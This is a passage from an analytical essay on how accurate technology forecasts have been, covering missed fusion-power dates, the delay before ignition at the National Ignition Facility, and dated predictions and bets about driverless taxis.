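Fusion researchers' standard reply is that the predicted dates were conditional on funding that governments then withheld. Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, writes in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that governments funded fusion "at a sub-critical level" for much of the time it was said to be thirty years away.

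The best evidence for this defence is the *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), which the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) published before the money ran out. It sets out five funding tracks, called "Logics". The costs are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 until the demonstration plant starts up.

| Track | Demonstration plant | Total cost |
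|---|---|---|
| I: research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | |
| II: moderate growth, one step at a time | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV: accelerated | About 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V: maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Tracks II, III and IV cost nearly the same in total, and track II, the slowest of the three, costs the most. A faster track would have given Congress an earlier date but required more spending in the peak years. Peak-year spending would have been about $0.9 billion on track II, $1.0 billion on track III and $1.3 billion on track IV.

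The planners also made the dates depend on experimental results, which people who cite the plan tend to leave out. They expected the first plant to be a tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber. Even with guaranteed track III funding, it would start in 1995 if the experiments went well and 2005 if they went badly. If the results were worse than that, the planners would reassess in 1982, and they gave no start date.

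*Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), a history from Congress's research service, includes a table of the funding Congress actually provided. Converted to 1978 dollars, the magnetic fusion programme received $325 million in 1978, when track III called for $410 million. It received about $273 million in 1985 against $686 million, and about $99 million in 1998 against $654 million. Funding was slightly above track II, the slow track, in 1978 but had fallen below it by 1980.

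From 1978 to 1998 the programme received about $4.5 billion, which was 29% of what track III required and as much as track III would have spent by 1985. The plan for 1985 was to have finished, or be well into, experiments on one large tokamak, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, and to be starting up its successor. By 1998 the Princeton machine had shut down, and the United States had never built a successor. American fusion was thirteen years behind the plan but roughly on schedule for the money spent. This is what one would expect if progress depends on total effort, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, though it doesn't show whether the later and harder steps would have gone to plan.

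Official dates also shifted when the budget changed. In 1974 US officials promised a demonstration reactor in the late 1990s. By 1976, according to Rowberg, Congress was hearing that the reactor could not be ready before 2005 to 2010. Congress objected, and in 1980 it passed a law setting a target of 2000. In *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, Dean (2004) describes the law as a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort and says the government never carried it out. In about 1984 the Department of Energy told Congress that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away.

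A government panel then proposed 2025 for a demonstration plant, in a report of about 1990 that assumed the yearly budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. The actual 1996 budget was $244 million. In its budget request for that year, the Department of Energy still gave about 2025 for a demonstration plant and about 2040 for a commercial one, but warned that tight budgets might delay them. It dropped the target date in the restructuring that followed. The goal of a plant by about 2000 had stayed in place from 1974 to 1980, before the date moved back 25 years and was then dropped. Each change followed a decision about money, whereas the averages from journal articles seem to drift.

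The planners wrote down the funding condition in 1976, before Congress failed to meet it, so the funding defence isn't an excuse made up afterwards. But anyone who knew that the date depended on money should have forecast the money as well. Congress's atomic energy committee had already approved a plan to double the fusion budget between 1968 and 1973, and then withdrawn its approval for lack of funds. Given that history, a forecaster in 1976 had good reason to put most of the probability on tracks I and II, but people remembered the date for track III.

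The people who blame the budget for fusion's delay are rarely neutral. Stephen Dean, whose history attributes much of the delay to funding, chaired the committee that planned the programme in 1976 and later ran Fusion Power Associates. He thinks, though nobody can check it, that magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition by 2004 if the government had built the compact tokamak that the 1990 panel wanted.

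### Projects that did get funded

Congress funded the Princeton tokamak expecting it to give the first major demonstration of scientific breakeven. Rowberg notes that the programme scheduled this demonstration several times and kept postponing it. By 2000 the best gain from any large tokamak running on real fusion fuel was about 0.6, still short of breakeven.

ITER, the international tokamak in southern France, is the more important case. Its partners spent the 1990s designing it but could not agree to build it, and the United States withdrew in 1998 before rejoining in 2003. Money certainly caused some of the delay up to that point. But in 2006 seven members, including the European Union, the United States and China, signed an agreement to build ITER and planned to switch it on in 2016. The project moved that date to 2019 in a 2010 schedule, and then to 2025 in a 2016 schedule. Science News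 repeated the 2025 date in its look back at Rose's forecast. In 2024 the project proposed a new date of 2034.

In 2006, ITER was scheduled to start up in 2016. By 2024, the date had moved to 2034, so startup was still ten years away. Over those 18 years, its members kept funding it and its cost went up several times over. The machine due to start in 2034 will be more complete than the one previously due in 2025, which would have run only a brief first test before years of further assembly. The date for running on deuterium and tritium, the fuel that a power plant would use, slipped by less in the last revision, from 2035 to 2039.

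ITER shows that a lack of money was not the only obstacle, though it doesn't refute the funding defence for the years before 1998. The project attributed its latest delays to the pandemic and to trouble with first-of-a-kind parts, such as sections of the reactor vessel that didn't fit together properly and cooling pipes that cracked. These faults came from the ordinary difficulty of building something enormous for the first time with parts from several continents, not from surprises in plasma physics. Anyone forecasting a date for a power plant has to allow for that difficulty too.

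Delays at ITER could also delay the plants meant to follow it. Two European roadmaps in Takeda and colleagues' sample show a small slip. The 2012 roadmap aimed for fusion electricity by 2050, and its 2019 successor projected that a demonstration plant would start operating in the 2050s. Since then, ITER's start has been delayed by another nine years.

### Where the dates stand in late 2026

Most new dates come from companies. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026) reports on the latest yearly survey by the Fusion Industry Association, the companies' trade body. The 56 firms surveyed raised $4.48 billion in the twelve months to July 2026, and firms have reported $14.24 billion in total since the surveys began in 2021. This money gives the funding defence its first real test in decades. The total is still short of the $15.5 billion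 planned for track III in 1976, which would be roughly $70 billion in today's money. It is also divided among dozens of rival designs, whereas the 1976 plan would have funded a single programme.

In the 2026 survey, 71% of the companies expected the first fusion plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. The share was higher in 2025, when 84% expected fusion electricity on the grid before the end of the 2030s and 53% expected it by 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) compares the 71% with "over two-thirds" in 2021 and concludes that confidence has grown.

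These percentages can be compared across years because the end of the 2030s is a fixed date, unlike "within 20 years". The share fell by 13 points between 2025 and 2026, a difference of about five companies. Six firms were new to the 2026 survey, three had left, and the wording may have changed. Over the full five years the share has hardly moved, so the industry's overall forecast looks fairly stable. The firms also need a date this early to raise money. On average, they put the cost of making a plant commercially viable at $2.7 billion, and a company that told investors to expect electricity in 2060 would struggle to raise that much.

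Forecasts with nearer dates are more informative because some can already be checked. A presentation by the Fusion Industry Association (2024), the industry's trade body, put "scientific proof of concept" in the mid-2020s, working pilot plants in the early 2030s and commercial fusion in the mid-2030s. Companies are running late on the first of these. Tammy Ma, who directs fusion technology at the laboratory that runs the National Ignition Facility (NIF), told Gizmodo in May 2026 that no other facility or approach had come close to NIF's energy gain. Her laboratory holds the record, but no company has published a result that contradicts her claim.

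Individual companies have missed dates as well:

- Lockheed Martin, the US defence company, said in October 2014 that it could have a prototype of a compact reactor in five years and a reactor in use in ten. Neither appeared.
- General Fusion, a Canadian firm, planned in 2021 to start up a demonstration machine in England in 2025. It never built that machine, and Physics World reports that the company now expects to finish work on a different one in 2028.
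- Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, planned in 2020 to have its SPARC tokamak running in 2025. By 2025 it was giving 2027.
- Helion, which Microsoft has signed up to buy power from, said in 2021 that its Polaris machine would show net electricity in 2024. Polaris only began operating at the very end of that year.

SPARC's schedule has slipped two years in five, a far better record than ITER's, and the company has been building a machine the whole time. It would be unfair to group it with Lockheed's reactor, which never got near a working prototype. Still, all four companies predicted dates that were too early, even though those dates were only three to ten years away.

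Five companies have now backed their promises with an agreement to sell power or something similar, including Commonwealth, which has one with Google. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028, which is early even by the industry's standards. When the trade body surveyed 53 companies in 2025, only three expected to deliver power before the 2030s (Jones, 2025, *Fusion energy expected in early 2030s indicates survey*).

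## Fusion ignition: forecasts before a threshold that was crossed

Forecasts of ignition at the US National Ignition Facility (NIF) are easier to judge than forecasts of fusion power plants, because ignition has happened and no power plant exists yet. The official deadline for ignition was the end of September 2012. It came in December 2022, ten years late and more than six years after government reviewers had stopped assuming it would happen.

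The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams into a metal can about a centimetre long. The can turns the light into X-rays, which blast the surface off a small capsule of hydrogen fuel, and the recoil crushes the fuel inside. For most official purposes, ignition meant producing more fusion energy than the laser light delivered.

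### Promises, a missed deadline and an "if"

The first forecast was of the laser energy needed for ignition. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that the physicist John Nuckolls, working with a pencil and a one-dimensional model in the 1960s, predicted about 1,000 joules. Ignition took two million joules.

As of 2005, the plan was to reach ignition by 2010. The government asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise it on defence, to assess the plan. According to *Study Cautiously Optimistic on Inertial Confinement Fusion*, JASON expected the critical technologies to be ready on time, though it called success in the first attempts "possible" but "unlikely". In April 2010 the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported much the same view from independent experts. By then the planned end of the ignition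 experiments had slipped a year, to September 2012 (*GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility*, Physics Today, 2010). The first attempts did not reach ignition, as both JASON and the GAO's experts had thought likely.

Livermore had already unveiled its next step, a power-plant project called LIFE, in November 2010. Nature's *Laser fusion nears crucial milestone* (2012), published less than seven months before the deadline, reported that the project's director thought a pilot plant could be feeding the grid by the early 2020s.

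In July 2012 an external review team said the laboratory would almost certainly miss the milestone even if it had until the end of the year, according to Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* (2012). The laser had exceeded its design power and energy, and computer models had predicted success. But the fuel was reaching only half the pressure that ignition was predicted to need, and yields were three to ten times too low for the fuel to start heating itself, according to *Report defines new path for NIF* (2012).

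Nuclear News (2013) reported that the 13 experts who reviewed the campaign as it ended found too many uncertainties to predict success or failure. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the weapons agency that funds NIF, also told Congress that it was too early to say. A National Academies committee judged that the missed deadline did not lessen the long-term technical prospects for this kind of fusion energy.

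The NNSA's next review, in May 2016, was more pessimistic. Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016) reports the agency's view that the question was "if" NIF could ignite "in its current configuration", rather than how soon. The agency now aimed to find out by 2020 whether NIF could ignite. Stephen Bodner, a former director of laser fusion at the US Naval Research Laboratory, called the review "confirmation of what I predicted". He had argued in 1995 that instabilities and magnetic fields would prevent the symmetrical implosions that ignition required. His claim looked fair in 2016, and he had been right to expect trouble with the implosions, but it did not prevent ignition.

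The review itself is harder to score because it gave no probability. Its qualification "in its current configuration" is also important, since the laboratory later improved the capsules and raised the laser's energy. But those were fairly modest changes to the same 192 beams and the same basic method. Someone who took the review to mean that NIF probably wouldn't work would have been badly misled.

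### The jump

In November 2013 NIF got 17 kilojoules of fusion energy from 1.9 megajoules of laser light, a gain of about 0.01. Wurzel and Hsu list 53 kilojoules for the best shot of 2017 and 56 for the best of 2019. If yield had kept growing at its 2013–2019 average of about 22% a year, it would have matched the laser energy in about 2037.

A shot at the National Ignition Facility in February 2021 yielded 170 kilojoules of fusion energy. Another on 8 August 2021 yielded 1.3 megajoules, eight times the yield of that spring's experiments and 25 times the 2018 record, according to Nuclear News' *National Ignition Facility experiment achieves record-breaking yield* (2021). Abu-Shawareb and colleagues (2024) report that 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.1 megajoules of fusion energy in December 2022. *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026) gives the record as 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules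 of laser light, set in April 2025.

### Why the yield rose so steeply

The implosion heats the centre of the fuel to tens of millions of degrees, and some of the nuclei fuse. About a fifth of the energy from each reaction goes to a helium nucleus, which tends to stop inside the fuel and heat it. Hotter fuel fuses faster, makes more helium and gets hotter still. But the fuel also loses heat by radiation and conduction, and it flies apart in about a tenth of a billionth of a second. If self-heating exceeds the losses in that time, the temperature rises faster and faster, and the burn spreads into the colder fuel around the centre.

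Self-heating is very sensitive to the quality of the implosion. Alexander, Benedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion*, use an approximation in which self-heating power rises with the cube of the fuel's temperature and the square of the product of its density and radius. If the temperature and that product each increase by 10%, self-heating power increases by about 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

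The feedback then multiplies this improvement. As a simple model, suppose that each unit of heat in the fuel causes enough fusion to return a fraction f of a unit before the fuel flies apart. That heat returns more heat in turn, and the total is

1 + f + f² + … = 1 / (1 − f)

When f is 0.5, self-heating doubles the heat. Raising f to 0.6 increases the multiple only to 2.5, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the multiple from 5 to 10. In real fuel, f also grows as the temperature rises, so the true curve is steeper until the fuel burns up or blows apart. In late 2013, self-heating was roughly doubling NIF's yield, according to a presentation by Livermore's John Edwards. In the simple model, a doubling corresponds to an f of 0.5, on the flat part of the curve.

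The same arithmetic helps explain the failure in 2012. *Progress towards ignition on the National Ignition Facility* reports that the team had reached about 80 to 90% of most design values, though not all in the same shot. At 85% of the planned temperature and 85% of the planned density times radius, self-heating has 0.85⁵, or 44%, of its planned power. A campaign could nearly meet every specification and still get a small fraction of the planned yield.

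Even after ignition, NIF's energy yield remains sensitive to small differences in the target and laser delivery. A shot in February 2025 yielded 5 megajoules. The record shot that April used the same target design and almost the same laser energy, but yielded 72% more. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) credits the improvement to a better-made target and better laser delivery. Omar Hurricane (2024), a physicist at the laboratory, lists this sensitivity among the things that turned out worse than the designers expected.

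The steep part doesn't last. Once most of the fuel is burning well, yield depends mainly on how much fuel there is and how much of it burns before it flies apart. Alexander and colleagues estimate that scaling up a NIF shot with a gain of 2.4 to reach a gain of 10 would take about five times the laser energy. (They work for Pacific Fusion, a company that wants to replace the lasers with pulses of electric current, so they have a reason to stress this.)

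### Were there signs before the jump?

The usual measure of progress comes from the British physicist John Lawson, who worked out in 1955 what a useful fusion reactor would need. The Lawson criterion now generally means the condition for self-heating to exceed all the losses. The fuel must be hot enough, and its density multiplied by the time it holds its heat (the confinement time) must be large enough. The triple product multiplies density, temperature and confinement time into one number. Wurzel and Hsu warn that this number can mislead, because extra density or time cannot make up for fuel that is too cold.

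Their data for four NIF shots show how little warning the triple product gave:

| Shot | Fusion energy (kilojoules) | Fuel temperature (million °C) | Fuel pressure (billion bar) | Triple product (10²² keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 53 | 52 | 360 | 1.7 |
| November 2019 | 56 | 53 | 169 | 0.88 |
| February 2021 | 170 | 66 | 304 | 1.3 |
| August 2021 | 1,300 | 126 | 561 | 1.6 |

The August 2021 shot produced about 25 times as much energy as the August 2017 shot, with a slightly lower triple product. The triple product was lower partly because fuel that ignites blows itself apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time. Hotter fuel also requires a lower triple product. The 2021 shot's doubled temperature does distinguish it from the others, but much of that heat came from the ignition itself, so nobody could have used the temperature as advance warning.

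Other measurements showed more progress, although none rose steadily for the whole decade. Between March 2014 and August 2017 the fuel pressure rose by about 60% and the triple product by about 55%, while the gain never got above 0.03. The shot of November 2019 matched the 2017 yield at less than half the pressure. In a chart, the laser-fusion physicist Debra Callahan (2024) credits the newest designs of that period with "increased coupling", meaning that more of the laser's energy reached the capsule. The chart also shows that the yield seemed to get stuck because each new design brought rapid progress only until it met the next obstacle. AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) also lists better capsules, three-dimensional simulations and better diagnostics among the improvements.

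The laboratory had measures designed to show how close it was to ignition. Spears, Glenzer and colleagues (2011), in *Performance metrics for Inertial Confinement Fusion implosions*, set out a framework for tracking the campaign, and Edwards's 2013 presentation put NIF at about 0.25 on one such scale, where ignition is at about 1. Forecasting a date also required knowing how fast the remaining obstacles would be overcome, and according to the 2016 review, the computer models were missing physics needed to predict ignition with confidence. Edwards, by then in charge of the ignition programme, wouldn't tell Physics Today that year whether he was optimistic.

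Tammy Ma, also of Livermore, did forecast from intermediate results, telling Congress that they had put the laboratory "on the threshold of fusion ignition". She was correct, but she said this after the August 2021 shot, when fusion energy had reached about 70% of the laser energy and the remaining gap was easy to see.

### Magnetic fusion: a smooth trend that stopped

Magnetic fusion looked much more predictable. In Wurzel and Hsu's compilation, the triple product of the best tokamaks rose from 2.0 × 10¹⁶ in the Soviet T-3 machine in 1969 to 7.9 × 10²⁰ in Princeton's Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor in 1995. That is a factor of about 40,000, or a doubling every 1.7 years for 26 years. Their 2025 update lists no tokamak that has beaten the 1995 figure. The best gain, 0.63, is nearly as old; the JET tokamak in England reached it in 1997. JET later set records for total fusion energy, including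 69 megajoules from one shot in 2023, but with gains below 0.4. (Those later campaigns were preparing for ITER and were not trying for a record gain.)

A forecaster who extended the trend in 1995 would have expected a tokamak to reach ITER's projected peak triple product, about nine times the Princeton record, in about 2000. Wurzel and Hsu show SPARC coming close to that level in 2027 and ITER reaching it in 2039, if both keep to schedule. The forecast would have been at least 27 years too early, even though it was based on a quarter of a century of remarkably regular data.

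Most of the line's rise came from a succession of new tokamaks, each hotter or better at holding its heat than the last. The line stopped after the 1990s because the next step needed a much larger and more expensive machine, and that machine, ITER, is still unfinished. A graph against calendar years doesn't show that the trend depends on funding for each new machine. Because of this dependence, the stall is weak evidence that the physics got harder. It fits the funding defence well, at least for the years before the ITER agreement.

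The record triple product also made breakeven look closer than it was. The Princeton shot with the record had a gain of only 0.16, because much of its triple product came from extremely hot ions. JET reached a gain of 0.63 with a triple product about 40% lower.

At NIF, extrapolating fusion output gave a date about 15 years too late, because output rises steeply near the threshold. In tokamaks, extrapolating a measure of the underlying conditions gave a date decades too early, because the effort to improve those conditions did not continue. A forecaster who switched from output to underlying conditions to avoid the first mistake could easily have made the second.

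### Ignition is not a power plant

The gains quoted for NIF compare the fusion energy released with only the laser energy that enters the target chamber. Kritcher (2023), in *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*, puts the electrical energy used for the December 2022 shot at 300 to 400 megajoules, about a hundred times the fusion energy released. Alexander and colleagues say the laser stores 330 megajoules for a full-power shot. Even the 2025 record shot released less than 3% of that.

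NIF turns about 0.7% of its stored energy into laser light on the target. A power plant with a laser that inefficient, converting 40% of its fusion heat into electricity, would need a gain of about 360 just to run the laser. Modern lasers might reach 10% efficiency, which would lower the required gain to 25. The government built NIF mainly for weapons research, so its designers were not aiming for either number. Ignition showed that a laser could make fusion fuel burn in a laboratory, but it was much less useful for forecasting when anyone would sell the electricity.

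The NNSA (2026) has approved an upgrade that will raise the laser's energy from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules. In *National Ignition Facility Update*, Brunton (2026), who directs NIF, now expects yields above 30 megajoules, a gain of about 12, from the upgraded laser, which would start up in 2032 "with the necessary funding levels". Brunton says the laboratory has had to cap the laser at 1.9 megajoules for now, less than it used for the shot that first passed breakeven, because late funding for refurbishment let debris damage the optics.

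## Promises, registered predictions and bets about self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a clearer test of forecasters than fusion power. Carmakers promised products by specific years, the roboticist Rodney Brooks has scored his own dated predictions every January since 2019, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano made about a dozen bets and lost them. Passengers can now pay for a ride with nobody at the wheel, so we can estimate how many years off each forecaster was.

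### What the companies promised

Executives made the six promises below between 2012 and 2017. Four of them picked a date four or five years away.

| Company | Date made | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | September 2012 | Ordinary people will ride in self-driving cars within five years (2017) | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
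| Renault-Nissan | January 2016 | Cars that cross city junctions without the driver's help by 2020 | In 2020 it sold only systems that a driver has to supervise |
| Ford | August 2016 | A mass-produced taxi with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021 | Argo, the start-up Ford relied on for the software, closed in October 2022 |
| Lyft | September 2016 | Self-driving cars will give most Lyft rides by 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving division to Toyota in 2021 |
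| Tesla | October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| General Motors (GM) | November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Cruise, its subsidiary, began driverless public rides in 2022, and GM closed it in 2024 |

Google and GM both started about three years late, and GM's taxis never reached the scale GM had told investors to expect. The other four promises went unfulfilled.

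Brooks keeps a longer list of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were for dates up to 2025, and by his count none of those has come true, even late. He is a strict judge, and the list isn't a fair sample because he compiled it to show how strong the hype was, but 0 out of 18 is still a terrible record.

Tesla's self-driving milestones have stayed about a year away, much as fusion was always said to be thirty years away. In October 2016 Elon Musk, its chief executive, promised the cross-country drive for 2017. In April 2019 he promised a million robotaxis for 2020. In 2025 he wanted to expand the company's new taxi service from Austin to six more cities by the end of the year, but according to Brooks it reached none of them. The Austin service had started with about 30 cars, each with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat.

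Promises like these are poor evidence of what people in the industry believed, because executives had investors to please and engineers to recruit, as the heads of fusion companies do now. In 2016, Christiano spoke to three people who worked on self-driving cars, and they thought that a 50% chance of self-driving cars in ten cities within seven years was crazily optimistic. Three people are a small sample, but they were far less optimistic than Ford's and Lyft's announcements that year.

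### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, near the peak of the enthusiasm, Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most of the predictions have a "no earlier than" year, before which he predicts the event will not happen. Some have a "by" year, and for the events he doubts most he writes "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

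These are the main items on driverless taxis:

| Event | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A service in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo carried passengers in Phoenix's suburbs in 2020 and in the city by 2022 |
| Such services in ten major cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Ten metropolitan areas in February 2026, but with cars that only work as taxis |
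| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | 14 cities |
| A service in one major city that picks up and drops off anywhere in its area | 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service has looked like this since 2024 |
| Services on every street of Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet |

A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event comes before the given date, so Brooks would still be correct if it came a century after. Only one of the 18 items in his table on cars also has a latest date. He expects a major city to ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area between 2027 and 2031. A forecaster who wanted a perfect score could have written 2100 beside everything. Many of Brooks's years were close enough to be risky, but later dates are still safer under this method.

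He does not take full advantage of this when he scores himself. In 2026 he judged that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, which makes sense only if he treats each year as a rough guess at the date. The clearest case is electric cars. He predicted that they would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027, and in 2025 their share was heading for less than 8%. His largest error may be that he was too pessimistic about driverless taxis. In January 2025 Brooks conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for 2032 or later, which would make it eight years early.

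Brooks declined to count it, because Waymo's cars can call on remote staff. He holds companies to their original promise of a car that needs no human input, and he calls near misses like this one "hemming and hawing". He had some reason to be suspicious, since Cruise admitted in 2023 that people had been stepping in a few percent of the time, and robotaxi companies seldom volunteer such numbers.

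Newer figures suggest that Brooks is too strict. In January 2026 he wrote that remote help was believed to happen every few miles. California's regulator now collects the number of stops at which Waymo's remote team helps a car. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 of these for July to September 2026, or one about every 200 miles. The count may leave out questions that staff answer while the car keeps moving. It works out to about 73 stops an hour across the state, so if each took five minutes, six people could handle the average load for a fleet of around 2,000 cars. Remote staff also mostly give advice, such as which lane to take, while the car does the driving, so by any ordinary standard the taxis are driverless.

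The load on the worst days can be far above the average, though. On 20 December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with no working lights, but at some of them they asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions until the company suspended the service. Brooks is right that the number of people on call matters, both in an emergency and for whether the business ever becomes profitable.

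### A dozen bets on ten cities

Early in 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed that he made about a dozen similar bets. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying the field.

His probability for July 2023 was 60% in April 2016, 50 to 60% in mid-2017 and under 50% by 2018. These revisions were in the right direction. In 2017 his median forecast was that the public would be able to hail a robotaxi in 10 to 20 US cities by mid-2023. He later wrote that the actual number was 0 or 1, depending on whether Phoenix counted.

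Christiano thinks in hindsight that he should have said 30 to 40%. He also thinks 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because the pandemic, regulators and individual companies' choices could all have changed the date by years. He may be right, but one failed forecast can't show whether 10% or 30% was the better estimate.

In July 2023, just after losing, he gave a new forecast in reply to a reader. His median estimate was that it would take about 2.5 years, until about January 2026, before a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the fifty largest US cities. He had first written two years and changed it within a minute, which he mentioned to show that the number was not firm.

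The tenth city opened between one and nine months after that, depending on what counts as a city and as open:

| Who can ride | Ten metropolitan areas | Ten of the fifty largest cities |
|---|---|---|
| Riders whom Waymo has invited | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| Anyone with the app | 20 August 2026 | 14 October 2026 |

On the February date, Waymo began inviting riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, which brought it to ten areas (Associated Press, *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*, 2026). Orlando has a large metropolitan area, but the city proper is not among the fifty largest. Without Orlando, the tenth was Nashville, where public rides began on 7 April, according to *Waymo Starts Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service in Nashville* (Panzer, 2026). Counting San Jose separately from San Francisco would change the April date to February and the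 October date to August.

Waymo later dropped the invitations and opened to everyone in Miami and Orlando in April, according to its *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026), in Nashville in June, and in Dallas and Houston in August. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced public openings in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October.

October is probably the fairest date to hold Christiano to. Waymo and Cruise were already carrying people from waiting lists in San Francisco in July 2023, and he did not count that as a public service. The tenth city therefore took about 3.2 years against his median of 2.5, which is a good forecast given that he expected about a 50% chance of a later date. He also gave a median of 3.5 years, or about January 2027, for a harder version in which a service has to cover more than half of a city's commutes. That milestone will almost certainly be late. In Houston,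 for example, Waymo serves about 50 of the city's roughly 640 square miles.

In 2016 his median date for ten cities was slightly before July 2023. By July 2023 it was about January 2026, a slip of roughly three years in seven. That rate is approximate because the definitions differ a little, but it is close to the half a year per year that Cotton-Barratt's model gives when total effort grows exponentially. The technology arrived within months of the revised date.

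### The trough and the recovery

In 2018 Waymo agreed to buy up to 20,000 cars from Jaguar, on top of the 62,000 minivans it had arranged to buy from Chrysler. Morgan Stanley analysts valued Waymo at $175 billion that year, then cut their estimate to $105 billion in 2019. Outside investors reportedly bought shares in 2020 at a valuation of about $30 billion. Uber and Lyft then got rid of their self-driving divisions, and Argo shut down. Ford's chief executive explained that profitable self-driving fleets were still a long way off.

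Cruise looked like the exception for a while. In 2023 it had about 400 cars in San Francisco and 200 in Texas and Arizona. That October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her along the road. Brooks notes that the company was not entirely forthcoming about it. Cruise stopped operating within weeks, and GM disbanded it in December 2024.

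Waymo meanwhile grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. It had taken four years to expand from Phoenix to San Francisco, according to EVMagz, but then added twelve more cities in about two years. It was serving 14 cities by 1 September 2026, when it began taking riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its fleet was at least 3,800 cars, under 5% of the vehicles it had lined up in 2018, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026).

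Extrapolating the growth in rides would again have produced too optimistic a forecast. Rides had doubled about every five months, and eWeek thought Waymo could reach a million a week by early 2026 if that rate continued. In February 2026, Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) gave a million a week as the company's target for the end of the year. The best current count covers only California, where Hubbard reports 1.53 million rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. California has a little over half of the fleet, so the national total would be around 650,000 a week if cars elsewhere were equally busy.

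Waymo's ridership in California reached a record in September, up 50% on a year earlier, but this growth was far slower than doubling every five months. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, and ridership dipped. Nearly 48% of its miles in the state that quarter were driven without a passenger.

### Was the pessimism as wrong as the optimism?

The optimists of 2016 were off by at least five years. Lyft predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides by 2021, but in late 2026 robotaxis are a normal way to travel only in parts of a few cities. Christiano's far more moderate forecast was off by about three years.

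Pessimism in the trough is harder to score because much of it took the form of closures and write-offs, with no date attached. Someone who decided in mid-2023 that ten cities were at least a decade off would have been wrong by about seven years, as large an error as most of the executives made. Scoring probabilities gives a similar result. A standard method is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst score. Christiano's 60% on ten cities by July 2023 scores 0.36. A person who in July 2023 gave only a 10% chance of ten large cities by the end of 2026 would score 0.81.

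Ford's statement has held up better. Waymo may still be a long way from a profit. Brooks puts its yearly revenue at about $350 million in late 2025, when it was considering a share sale that would value it at around $100 billion. The companies that quit may also have been right about their own prospects. Brooks expects that only firms with enormous capital can keep competing, and the two he takes seriously belong to Google's parent company and Amazon.

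Cruise's collapse was mostly due to problems at Cruise, and the clearest mistake was to treat it as evidence about self-driving technology in general. Fourteen months after GM closed Cruise, Waymo was operating in ten metropolitan areas with a similar kind of car. In 2018 people had made the same mistake in the optimistic direction, when they took one company's plans to buy tens of thousands of vehicles as evidence that self-driving was nearly ready.

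### Why demonstrations misled

Andrej Karpathy's perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 shows how little a demonstration can prove. If the ride was ten miles long, a car that fails once every 3.3 miles on average would still have had a 5% chance of completing it without a fault, so the ride ruled out only cars worse than that. Human drivers in the places where Waymo operates have a crash with a serious injury about once every 4.8 million miles, according to the benchmark Waymo uses (0.21 per million miles). The ride gave no information about the roughly six tenfold improvements needed to get from 3.3 miles to 4.8 million.

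The comparison exaggerates the gap, since most failures hurt nobody. But if each tenfold cut in failures takes about the same work, as Karpathy believes, then most of the work was unseen. He estimated that his team at Tesla made two or three such cuts in five years. At that pace, six cuts would take 10 to 15 years, which from 2014 gives a date between 2024 and 2029. Nobody knew the pace in 2014, and Waymo's may differ from Tesla's.

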